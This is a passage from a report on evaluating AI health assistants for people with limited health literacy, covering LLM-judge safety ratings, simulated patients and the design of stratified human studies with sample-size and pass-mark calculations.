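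| Model that answered | Context-blind | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The answers were the same in every column. For highly vulnerable people, the score dropped by about two points, from safe to somewhat unsafe.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. The judge considered this safe for a general reader. But one profile was of a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and counting and measuring could trigger a relapse for her. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

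The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. The context-aware instructions told the judge that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules implied, and that users with low vulnerability may score 1 point higher. If the judge had always made these adjustments, they would account for about half of the two-point drop and for 2 points of the 2.3- to 2.5-point difference between the low- and high-vulnerability columns. These are upper limits, because the judge may have made the adjustments much less often. Repeating the experiment without that instruction would take few resources and would show how much of the drop it caused.

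Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions. They refined the instructions by reading the judge's reasoning on trial examples, but they didn't check its scores against human experts' scores. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) summarises a separate study by In and colleagues (2025), which also used invented users. That study found that 20 leading models failed user-specific safety standards far more often than general benchmarks suggest.

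### What people would tell the assistant

Real users often mention something about themselves, which might help the assistant give safer advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. For each topic, they chose the details using either 10 professionals' ranking of which mattered most for safe advice or 100 regular language model users' ranking of which they would be most likely to mention.

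The extra details helped highly vulnerable people most. Their context-aware score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the context-blind score. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. For the health topics, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five details.

Neither education nor technical literacy was in the top five for any topic on either list, so the experiment never tested what happens when a user tells the assistant about either one. The users' ranking also suggests that few people would think to mention them, and shame could make someone who reads poorly even less likely to. But how participants ranked details in a survey may not reflect what they write when they are worried about a symptom.

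### Donated ChatGPT histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tried a similar method on real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories, from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored ChatGPT's replies on the 7-point scale from Kempermann and colleagues. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. The median score was 6 in every country, but 21% to 26% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The high-risk rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, and 8% to 12% for questions about general health information.

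Scoring a conversation by its worst reply makes long conversations look riskier. If 5% of replies are high-risk and they occur independently, about 10% of conversations with two replies would count as high-risk, compared with 23% of those with five. This may partly explain why the rate of high-risk conversations rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, if people had longer conversations with the newer models. The rate was lower for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

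The researchers then gave the judge a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an illness, a medicine or money trouble. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 users.

| Country | High-risk without the user's history | High-risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

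The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Risk ratings for fitness advice changed most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous after surgery or with an ulcer.

Random variation in the judge's scores can't easily explain the drop in scores, since about three times as many conversations lost points as gained them. But the instructions could have biased the scores. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they used Kempermann and colleagues' scoring rules unchanged, which may include the option to deduct a point for vulnerable users. Average scores fell by only 0.58 to 0.73 points, so frequent use of that option could produce the whole average drop, but not the falls of three points or more in 12% to 15% of conversations.

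Human checking was limited here too. One researcher read 400 conversations, including 128 that the judge had rated high-risk without the user's history, and found a specific fault in each of the 128. In 61, the advice was incorrect or harmful, and in 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. This is some evidence that the flagged conversations had real problems, though a reader looking for faults in flagged answers is likely to find them. The check also didn't cover risky answers that the judge missed or the ratings that used the profiles.

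### Whether the results apply to health literacy

Both studies make it plausible that ratings made without information about the user miss serious risks. They don't show how much of the missed risk comes from limited health literacy. The second study used the first's rating method, so the two are not independent evidence.

In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, highly vulnerable people had several problems at once, such as poverty, isolation, illness and low technical literacy, so the two-point drop could come entirely from illness and poverty. Technical literacy is different from health literacy. The 17-year-old recovering from anorexia used her phone constantly and would probably have understood the weight-loss advice very well, which is partly why it was dangerous.

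The example closest to a literacy problem involves a delivery driver with a high school diploma who asked what to do with a small inheritance. The answer mentioned "T-bills" and "CD ladders", and Kempermann and colleagues argue that such terms could stop him from acting at all. But he earned $18,000 a year and had expensive credit card debt, and the answer first suggested putting all the money into savings. The judge could have given it a low score for that suggestion alone.

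Separating the effect of health literacy from that of other user traits would require pairs of profiles that differ only in health literacy. Even then, the result would be a model's estimate of what a person with limited health literacy would understand, and nobody has checked such estimates against comprehension tests.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recorded only their participants' age and gender. When the judge was given user profiles, conversations from people aged 36 or over were more likely to change from low-risk to high-risk than those from people aged 18 to 25. The researchers attribute this to older users having revealed more illnesses and medicines, not to ChatGPT treating them differently. This dependence on what users reveal could hide a literacy gap. Someone who doesn't know the name of her condition, or doesn't realise that it matters, will reveal less about it, so her profile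 will give the judge fewer reasons to call an answer unsafe for her.

Context-aware rating is also better at detecting advice that is unsuitable for the user than advice that the user misunderstands. A judge who knew the woman's age, illnesses and medicines could reasonably rate the earlier advice about fainting as very safe for her, even if she misread it and stopped taking her tablets.

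## Simulated patients with low health literacy

Evaluators can find out what users understand by questioning them, but recruiting people with limited health literacy can be slow. Some researchers instead have a language model play the patient, talk to the assistant and then answer questions about the conversation. Simulated patients don't get tired or drop out, and an evaluator can run hundreds of conversations in a few hours.

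Shawon and colleagues used simulated patients to test how an antidepressant decision aid handles everyday wording. For this, the model playing the patient only has to imitate a way of speaking. A test of comprehension also requires it to reproduce a real patient's misunderstandings.

### How a simulated patient works

Before patients leave hospital, a nurse or doctor should explain their diagnosis and what to do at home. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in this role, using 320 cases built from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised US hospital records. Llama 3.3, an older open model, played every patient.

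A written description sets each simulated patient's health literacy, education, personality and memory of their own medical history. In half the cases, the patient has low health literacy. This patient can't reliably interpret prescription labels, misreads numbers such as dosing intervals, depends on family to explain medical information, and hides confusion by nodding or agreeing. In the other half, the patient reads discharge instructions accurately and notices gaps in the plan.

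A simulated patient's education and health literacy can conflict. Jang and colleagues assigned the two separately, so some patients probably have little schooling and high health literacy. Real people can have this combination, but these patients' descriptions state both that they struggle with words like "hypertension" and that they read clinical summaries without help.

The tested model, which plays the educator, has information that the patient lacks:

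| Information | Educator | Patient in the conversation | Patient during the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge note, with new medicines, appointments and warning signs | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnosis and medical history | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient's literacy, education and personality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcript of the conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The educator works through a list of topics, and the patient replies in character. A third model silently checks each turn. If the patient slips out of character or invents facts, this supervisor corrects the patient's instructions or has the patient try again, but it never changes what the educator writes. The conversation normally ends when the educator has covered every topic and both sides have said goodbye, with a limit of 100 turns.

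The patient then answers six open questions, such as which symptoms should bring them back to hospital and which medicines they should take. The researchers remove the diagnosis and medical history from the patient's description first, so that the answers have to come from the conversation. If a topic never came up, the patient should answer "I don't know". A model judge compares each answer with the discharge note and gives 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. A patient with three correct answers, two partly correct and one wrong would score:

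(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.67

### What DischargeBench found

Simulated patients averaged the highest comprehension score with GPT-5.5 (0.72) and the lowest with MedGemma 4B, a small medical model (0.42). The judge also checked the educators' statements, and classed only about 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's claims as dangerous advice that wasn't in the note. Counting only dangerous statements would have made GPT-5.5 look almost perfect, although its patients lost more than a quarter of the available points.

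Some of the lost points come from topics the educator never covered. On a separate checklist, GPT-5.5 covered only about 70% of the discharge topics. The checklist is somewhat harsh, because it includes procedures even for patients who had none, but omissions probably explain a good part of the low scores. An evaluator could separate omissions from misunderstanding by scoring only the questions whose answers appear in the transcript.

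Jang and colleagues tell the educator each patient's literacy level and ask it to adapt. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model notices that someone is struggling. A real assistant usually has to work this out from the conversation, and people who hide their difficulties give it few clues.

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained models to correct health misinformation and to decide when to ask the user a question first. Each simulated user had one of three health literacy levels, which the tested model was not told and had to infer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards well-adapted answers and penalises extra questions, the trained models scored 0.65 to 0.68 with users at the lowest level and 0.74 to 0.77 with those at the highest. These scores come from a judge's rating of the answers, and nobody tested what the simulated users had understood.

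DischargeBench reports its main results by personality and diagnosis. Every model got its lowest comprehension scores with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. Diagnosis made little difference to comprehension.

The appendices break down one result by health literacy, the share of conversations that ended early or reached the turn limit. It was 8.2% for high-literacy patients and 5.6% for low-literacy patients. Most of these failures happened because the simulated patient broke character, so they don't show how well the educators taught. Jang and colleagues don't report comprehension scores by literacy level, although each model had 800 conversations with patients at each level. They plan to release the full records, and this comparison would be easy to add.

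Even then, it would leave out many of the people of most interest. All the patients are aged 18 to 65, but the national surveys found that limited health literacy was most common among older people. The researchers also excluded anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive condition.

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, did compare literacy levels, but mainly on the quality of the conversation. It tested 18 models on 49 cases. A model judge scored most of the models higher for clear language and empathy when the simulated patient had high health literacy. The gap tended to grow with model size among Qwen models, though only six were compared. The models may really have explained things better to high-literacy patients, or the judge may have scored conversations higher when the patient was articulate.

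### Whether a model can play someone who doesn't understand

A capable model can write like a confused person while understanding everything it reads. If an educator says, "Discontinue the anticoagulant 48 hours prior to your procedure," a simulated patient might reply, "All these pills, I can't keep up," and then correctly answer that it should stop its blood thinner two days before the operation. The evaluator would conclude that the explanation had worked, even though many real patients would not have understood it.

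The model may also make the opposite error. Because the description includes misreading numbers as a trait of patients with low health literacy, the model may give a wrong dose to fit the character, even after an explanation that almost anyone would have followed. This would create the appearance of a literacy gap where there was none, whereas the first error would hide a real one.

DischargeBench makes the first error more likely by letting the simulated patient see the whole transcript while it answers, whereas a real patient has to remember the conversation. The reading levels are weak evidence of the same problem. The three OpenAI models wrote at Flesch-Kincaid grades of 8.5 to 10.6 and got the three highest comprehension scores, from 0.59 to 0.72. Four models that wrote more simply, at grades 6.5 to 7.9, scored between 0.42 and 0.55. We would expect this pattern if the simulated patient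 can read anything and its score depends mainly on how much the educator covers. The evidence is weak because readability formulas poorly predict what real people understand.

The results for distrustful patients may be an example of the second error. Their scores were low mostly because they didn't restate their diagnosis. But their description includes an instruction to refuse questions that seem intrusive, which still applies during the comprehension questions. Some of them may have understood the diagnosis and refused to restate it.

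A simulated patient may also answer from the underlying model's prior knowledge. In DischargeSim, patients took a multiple-choice exam with three options per question, so guessing would score about 33%. After talking to the weakest educator, whose language the judge rated 1.47 out of 5, they still got 53% right. The educator evidently conveyed some information, but general medical knowledge could have helped with the other correct answers. DischargeBench clearly improves on this by asking open questions and removing the diagnosis beforehand.

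### What the realism ratings cover

Jang and colleagues had two emergency physicians talk to 48 of the simulated patients. For each trait, the physicians agreed in at least 91% of ratings that the patient portrayed it well. But for health literacy, they rated only whether the patient's "use of language" matched the assigned level, so the ratings support the realism of the patients' speech but not of their comprehension. A physician would also struggle to judge comprehension from a conversation, because a patient who is supposed to hide confusion may say "Okay, got it" whether or not they have understood.

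Song and colleagues also had people rate their simulated users. On average, the users scored higher for staying consistent (4.64 out of 5) than for matching their assigned literacy and beliefs (3.87). These raters didn't compare the simulated users' comprehension with real people's either.

*Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest check of simulated patients against real readers. The study had 96 people read part of a hospital discharge summary and answer ten questions, then asked GPT-4 to answer as someone with a similar background. On the eight questions about information in the summary, GPT-4's answers matched those of people with a degree 88% of the time and those of people without one 72%. Random answers would have matched about 28% of the time.

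GPT-4 was therefore less accurate for the less educated group. It also underestimated how difficult people found long texts, which matters for assistants because their answers are often long. 30% of people rated the longest and hardest summary "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult", but GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 also never answered "I don't know", though some people did on several questions.

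But this study grouped people by education, which predicts health literacy poorly, and only eight participants had not finished high school. Several questions, such as "Do you know the names of all your medications?", were closer to self-ratings than to comprehension tests. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might imitate readers better, but researchers would have to test this.

PatientSim, a simulator by Kyung and colleagues that influenced the design of DischargeBench, varies a patient's language proficiency, personality, memory and confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) used PatientSim to test diagnostic conversations and found that its patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis, so it made them vaguer about where a symptom was, when it began and what made it worse. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic. *VeriSim* (2026) raises the concern that a model told to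 play someone with memory loss may invent a timeline that contradicts the medical record. An evaluator could then blame the assistant for bad advice that resulted from the simulator's mistake.

Simulated patients may also be caricatures. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated users to test how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. It left race out of the users' descriptions and didn't give their names to the model playing them, because the model might act out stereotypes. A model may likewise play everyone with low health literacy as a poorly educated person who speaks in short, simple sentences. The evaluation would then miss university graduates who have limited health literacy.

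### How simulated users differ from real ones

Three recent studies compare simulated users with real people more directly, though mostly outside health. The largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people act as customers of an airline or online shop and talk to an AI agent. It then gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators.

The index combines six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover how users speak, how much information they give at once, how they ask for clarification and how they react to mistakes. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

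The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and adapted to the agent's mistakes without objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. This behavior would be particularly misleading in a test for users with limited health literacy, who may not know which facts matter and may be too embarrassed to say they are confused. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so people with real problems might differ from the simulators even more.

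Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulation works equally well for different groups. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did online shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. They then calculated how far the simulated success rates were from the real ones:

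calibration error = sum over levels of (share of conversations at the level × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

Suppose two levels are equally common. With simulated users, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on the first level and 80% on the second. With real people, it succeeds 35% and 65% of the time. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 15 points because it includes errors that cancel out in an average.

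| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

By design, the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. This nearly matched the rate for real speakers of Standard American English but overestimated the rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. The gap in success between the two dialects grew with age, to about 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Calibration error didn't rise steadily with age in either dialect. For young adults, it was 18.9 points in India and 13.0 among speakers of Standard American English.

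Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same generic simulated user. They found that this user represented some groups much worse than others, but they did not test whether a model told to play a member of each group would do better.

The third study suggests that adding detail to the description can make some things worse. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) introduced realsim, a method for comparing simulated conversations with real ones on eight dimensions, including emotion, errors and what the user seems to know. They collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, 215 of them about general health, mental health or nutrition, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks.

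Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a description that suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The description also made what it revealed about itself less realistic. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with real users, the difference rose from 58.0 to 91.5. The two other models tested both ways also did worse with a description. A model given a page of traits for a simulated patient may likewise show all of them.

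UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was the most realistic simulator overall, though some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. General health was one of the areas where simulators matched real users' knowledge least well, because real users knew more about their situation, and in more specific detail.

Real users also made more language errors than most of the simulators, yet their writing had a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade (11.4) than that of most simulators, possibly because people often leave out full stops. A low grade is therefore poor evidence that a simulated patient writes like someone with limited health literacy.

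None of these studies compares people by health literacy. Seshadri and colleagues recorded education and experience with AI, and Liu and colleagues worked from chat logs. The three studies give good reason to expect simulated patients to be too easy to help, but they can't show how large the error is for people with limited health literacy.

### Where simulation is useful now

Simulated patients are most useful for finding failures that don't depend on how well the simulating model imitates misunderstanding. An evaluator can check whether an assistant asks about other medicines, gives the warning signs and responds when a patient says something is unclear. If an assistant fails to do these things with a cooperative simulated patient, it will probably fail with many real ones, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will succeed with them. Jang and colleagues likewise describe DischargeBench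 as a screening step before tests with people.

An evaluator can also write the misunderstanding into the script. For example, a simulated patient could tell every assistant that she will stop her blood pressure tablets if she faints, and the evaluator could count how many correct her. The model playing the patient then doesn't have to predict what a person with limited health literacy would get wrong. Teach-back sessions with real patients are the best source of such lines.

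The evaluator shouldn't tell the assistant the simulated patient's literacy level. Repeating the same cases with that information would show how much the assistant depends on it. If the simulated patient's messages are realistic, much better results in the repeated cases would suggest that the assistant can adapt to low health literacy but fails to detect it.

### How to validate simulated comprehension

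A simple first check is to keep a finished conversation the same and change only the simulated patient's literacy level before asking the comprehension questions. Any change in the average score beyond the usual variation between runs then comes from the simulated patient, not the educator. The evaluator can also keep the patient the same and replace a plain explanation with a technical one that contains the same facts. If a patient with low health literacy scores equally well on both, the score is probably useless for detecting hard language.

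These checks can reveal a bad simulator, but showing that one is good requires real people whose health literacy the researchers have tested. They could read the same explanations as the simulated patients and answer the same questions, scored the same way. Ideally, some would also talk to the assistant, because a simulator that understands explanations as a person would may still ask the assistant different questions.

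A simulated patient should reproduce both the size of the literacy gap and the particular points that people misunderstand. Suppose an explanation has ten instructions, and people with limited health literacy typically misunderstand three of them. A simulated patient that misunderstands three at random has the right error rate, but on average only about one of its three will be an instruction that people misunderstand (3 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.9). A developer who rewrote those three would mostly be rewriting instructions that people already understand.

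The researchers should then repeat the comparison on assistants that they didn't use to adjust the simulator. They would also have to repeat it whenever they changed the model that plays the patient. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, replacing the model that simulated the user changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

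## Designing an evaluation that reports results by literacy level

Evaluators can't yet rely on simulated patients to misunderstand what real people misunderstand, so an evaluator who wants to know how an assistant serves people with limited health literacy has to recruit such people and report their results separately. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that reporting results by group involves many choices, even though it sounds simple. Some choices change the results, and others affect the people whose data the evaluator uses.

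The design below keeps much of the structure of a drug label study but replaces the label with a conversation. The drug, naloxone, reverses opioid overdoses. Companies told the FDA that having to run consumer studies discouraged them from trying to sell it without a prescription, so the agency wrote a label itself and paid contractors to test it in 2018. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results for 710 people, 237 of them with low literacy.

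### Choosing the tasks

The evaluator starts with decisions where a misunderstanding could injure someone. For naloxone, the FDA chose eight objectives, including checking the person, giving the first dose and calling 911 immediately. Suitable tasks for an assistant evaluation include measuring a child's dose and deciding whether a symptom can wait or whether to stop a medicine.

For each task, the evaluator writes down the safe actions and the dangerous ones before anyone talks to the assistant. The list has to describe actions rather than sentences to remember, because the assistant's wording varies. For the woman with new blood pressure tablets, the safe plan is to keep taking them for now and contact her doctor the same day if she faints.

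Evaluators should also count unnecessary care as a harm. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency would treat sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. An evaluator who counted only missed emergencies would reward an assistant that did this.

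### Recruiting by literacy

The evaluator gives each volunteer a scored literacy test and fills a quota for each group, ideally half with limited literacy and half with adequate literacy. The naloxone study had a target of 30% of participants with low literacy on the REALM and reached 33%.

Online panels are a poor source of participants with limited health literacy, because panel members are used to reading instructions and filling in forms. For the FDA's naloxone study, contractors interviewed everyone in person. They recruited opioid users and their friends and families mainly through community organisations, online adverts and referrals from other participants. For the general public, they used market research sites experienced in recruiting people with low literacy. The 710 interviews took just over ten weeks. An evaluator of assistants could also recruit at libraries, adult education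 classes and clinic waiting rooms. Only 31 of the naloxone participants were 65 or older. An evaluation of assistants would need far more, because limited health literacy is most common in that age group.

Some people will feel ashamed of being tested. The interviewer can truthfully say that the assistant is being evaluated, but people should still know before they agree to take part that the session includes a reading test and who will see their score. The evaluator should store scores under code numbers, separately from names. The consent form can also be a barrier. Liu and Liu recommend testing consent screens with people who have limited health literacy and measuring how many understand them, find them a burden or give up, as well as how many click "agree".

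Group results can also stigmatise people who never took part. In the naloxone study, wrong answers about calling 911 were more common among Black participants, but 56% of the low-literacy group was Black, compared with 19% of the others. The contractors noted that literacy might explain the racial difference. Reporting results by race alone could have led readers to attribute the wrong answers to race.

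### The session

Each participant receives a situation and a phone with the assistant open. A written case that mentions "hypertension" gives participants a word they might not have used, so the situation is better presented as a short recording of a woman describing her morning, together with her pill box. Participants then type or speak to the assistant in their own words for as long as they like, and the interviewer doesn't help with phrasing.

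Next, the interviewer asks participants what they would do. In the naloxone study, participants imagined having to use the drug on a friend and talked through their actions, then answered questions about invented people. Participants in an assistant study should be able to scroll back through the conversation, as they could at home.

People find it easier to advise an invented woman than to judge their own case. The FDA has guidance on self-selection studies, which test whether people can tell from a label if a drug is suitable for them. The FDA's label comprehension guidance suggests including extra people who shouldn't take the drug, since they are at greatest risk. An evaluator could likewise recruit some people who take blood pressure tablets and ask what they would do in their own case. A pharmacist or nurse should then correct any dangerous misunderstanding before participants leave.

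The evaluator keeps the full conversation because it shows where a dangerous plan came from. Suppose a participant says that the woman should stop her tablets. If the participant never mentioned the tablets to the assistant, the assistant should have asked about medicines. If the assistant recommended stopping them, its answer was unsafe. If it recommended continuing, the participant misunderstood. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single error rate would not show which one occurred.

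A participant who says she would ring the doctor may not do so when she is frightened and alone. A phone call a few days later, asking what participants remember and would do now, would cost little and catch some of the difference between plans and actions.

### Weighting errors by severity

Some mistakes matter much more than others, so the evaluator asks clinicians to weight each one before the study begins. The weights and error rates below are invented.

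| Error | Weight | Limited health literacy | Adequate health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stop the tablets without asking anyone | 10 | 8% | 2% |
| Would wait a week after fainting | 10 | 6% | 3% |
| Would go to an emergency department for mild dizziness | 2 | 10% | 12% |
| Can't say what might be causing the dizziness | 1 | 30% | 20% |

Among 100 people with limited health literacy, the four rates add up to 54 errors, compared with 37 among 100 others, or about one and a half times as many. The severity score is the sum of each weight multiplied by its number of errors:

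limited: 10 × 8 + 10 × 6 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 190

adequate: 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 2 × 12 + 1 × 20 = 94

When errors are weighted by severity, people with limited health literacy do twice as badly as other users. But the weights are value judgements, and a weighted total lets good results on minor errors offset dangerous ones. The total is useful for comparing drafts of an assistant, but a decision about release should be based on the rate of each dangerous error.

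Scoring rules can change the literacy gap as much as weights can. In the naloxone study, 98% of people with normal literacy and 93% of those with low literacy gave a correct or acceptable answer about what the drug is for, a gap of 5 points. When only strictly correct answers counted, the rates were 71% and 39%, a gap of 31 points. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the data could report a small gap or a large one. The evaluator should publish the scoring rules before seeing the data and hide participants' literacy groups from the scorers.

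### How many people to test

To find a literacy gap reliably, the evaluator needs enough people in both groups. With *a* and *b* for the two groups' error rates, the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*a* × (1 − *a*) + *b* × (1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size, which statisticians call 80% power. For error rates of 25% and 15%:

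*n* = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 = 247.3

The study therefore needs 248 people per group, or 496 altogether. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Error rate, limited | Error rate, adequate | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 15% | 3% | 86 |
| 25% | 15% | 248 |
| 20% | 15% | 903 |

Without a quota, if one person in five has limited health literacy, the evaluator would have to recruit about 1,240 people to get 248 from that group. The other group would then have 992 people, more than it needs, and the extra precision would allow a somewhat smaller study. About 865 people, 173 of them with limited health literacy, would give the same 80% power, but that is still many more than the 496 needed with a quota.

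Even with a quota, the evaluator still has to screen about 1,240 people to find 248 with limited health literacy. The quota saves time by reducing the number of sessions. If screening takes 3 minutes and a session takes 45, the quota design needs about 434 hours of interviewing and the 865-person design needs about 692.

Giving each person several cases reduces the number of people needed even more. If each person does *m* cases, the number of answers required rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between one person's errors on different cases. With four cases and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 471 answers, which 118 people can provide. The total falls from 496 people to 236. That sample is large enough to estimate the average gap across the four cases, but not the gap on each one.

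A quick but inaccurate screener can cancel these savings. If it misclassifies enough people to halve the observed gap, the study needs roughly four times as many participants, so a three-minute scored test is well worth the time.

Evaluators often also want to report on smaller groups, such as people over 70 with limited health literacy who are not native speakers. They usually analyse each group separately, but the groups soon become tiny as characteristics are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) introduces a statistical model that can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This could make a stratified study more informative for the same money, but evaluators would still need to recruit people with limited health literacy.

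### Comparing two assistants

A developer may want to show that a new assistant has a smaller literacy gap than the old one. Detecting a difference between the two assistants' gaps takes about four times as many people as detecting a gap of the same size in one assistant.

A gap is the difference between two error rates, each with its own random error. Comparing two gaps involves four error rates, which doubles the variance of the result (the square of its typical random error). To offset this, each group has to be twice as big. Because there are also four groups instead of two, the total sample has to be four times as large, which is 1,984 people in the example above.

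That is enough to detect a 10-point difference between the gaps, such as 10 points for one assistant and none for the other. If an update halves a 10-point gap, detecting that 5-point change takes about four times as many people, or nearly 8,000. Most developers should therefore not promise to show that an update has narrowed the gap. The same calculation applies to comparing an assistant with a web search or with no help.

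If everyone tried both assistants, on different cases and in random order, the study would need fewer participants. But people learn from the first conversation, which can affect the second, and those who are new to assistants may learn the most.

### A pass mark for the weaker group

A developer who can't afford to compare gaps can still check that the assistant is good enough for the group that does worse. They could apply the FDA's pass rule for labels to each literacy group separately. For example, the assistant might pass if, in each group, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of people choosing a safe action is at least 90%.

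One way to calculate that lower end is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the share of correct answers, *n* for the number of people and *z* = 1.96:

lower end = [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* − *z* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Suppose 141 of 150 people with limited health literacy choose a safe action. That is 94%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 89.0%, below the 90% needed to pass, so the assistant fails. It would have passed if 143 people had chosen safely, or if the group had been about 217 people with the same 94% result.

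An assistant with a true rate of 94% would need a test with about 390 people from the weaker group to have an 80% chance of passing. If its answers were clearer and its true rate were 97%, it would need only about 110, so the test would cost less to run.

Whether the naloxone results meet the FDA's targets depends heavily on which group is judged. The FDA applied the targets to the whole sample, and the table also shows how the low-literacy group did against them.

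| Message | Target | Everyone: correct (lower end) | Low literacy: correct (lower end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0%) | 91.6% (87.3%) |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9%) | 94.9% (91.3%) |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9%), fails | 81.4% (75.9%), fails |
| All three steps above | 85% | 81.1% (78.0%), fails | 67.5% (61.2%), fails |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8%) | 86.9% (81.9%), fails |
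| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8%) | 83.1% (77.7%), fails |
| What the drug is for | 80% | 96.5% (94.9%) | 93.2% (89.3%) |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6%) | 87.3% (82.4%) |

The label missed two targets for the whole sample and would have missed four for people with low literacy. Among people with normal literacy, 94.7% said they would call 911 immediately, and the lower bound of the interval was 92.3%. If the contractors had recruited only people with normal literacy, the instruction to call 911, which was the most important one, would have met its target.

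The FDA still judged the results acceptable. It noted that the 911 result was close to its target and that the scoring had been strict. Of the 69 people who got that step wrong, 22 mentioned calling 911 later in the interview. Many others planned to call, but only after seeing whether the dose had worked. The agency asked companies to try clearer wording, but let them use the tested label if nothing worked better.

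This was probably sensible, because without the product a bystander might have had no naloxone to give. Similar reasoning could apply to an assistant if many users would otherwise get no advice at all. But a developer can nearly always argue that a result was close, so someone independent should decide whether to excuse a failure and should publish the reasons.

Setting a pass mark only for the gap in error rates between literacy groups would be a mistake. If an update left one group's error rate at 25% and raised the other's from 15% to 23%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2 without helping anyone. Reports should therefore give both groups' error rates and the gap, each with a confidence interval.

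### Cheaper tests, and new versions of the model

A large AI company can afford several hundred interviews, but a small one might not be able to. Evaluators can use two cheaper designs to find some of the same problems before recruiting participants.

The simplest design is to send the assistant the same facts in several wordings. Fifty cases in three wordings, each repeated ten times to allow for chance variation, give 1,500 answers. A model judge can check these against a list of warnings in an afternoon. This test can show whether plain wording leads to worse advice, but not whether anyone understands the advice.

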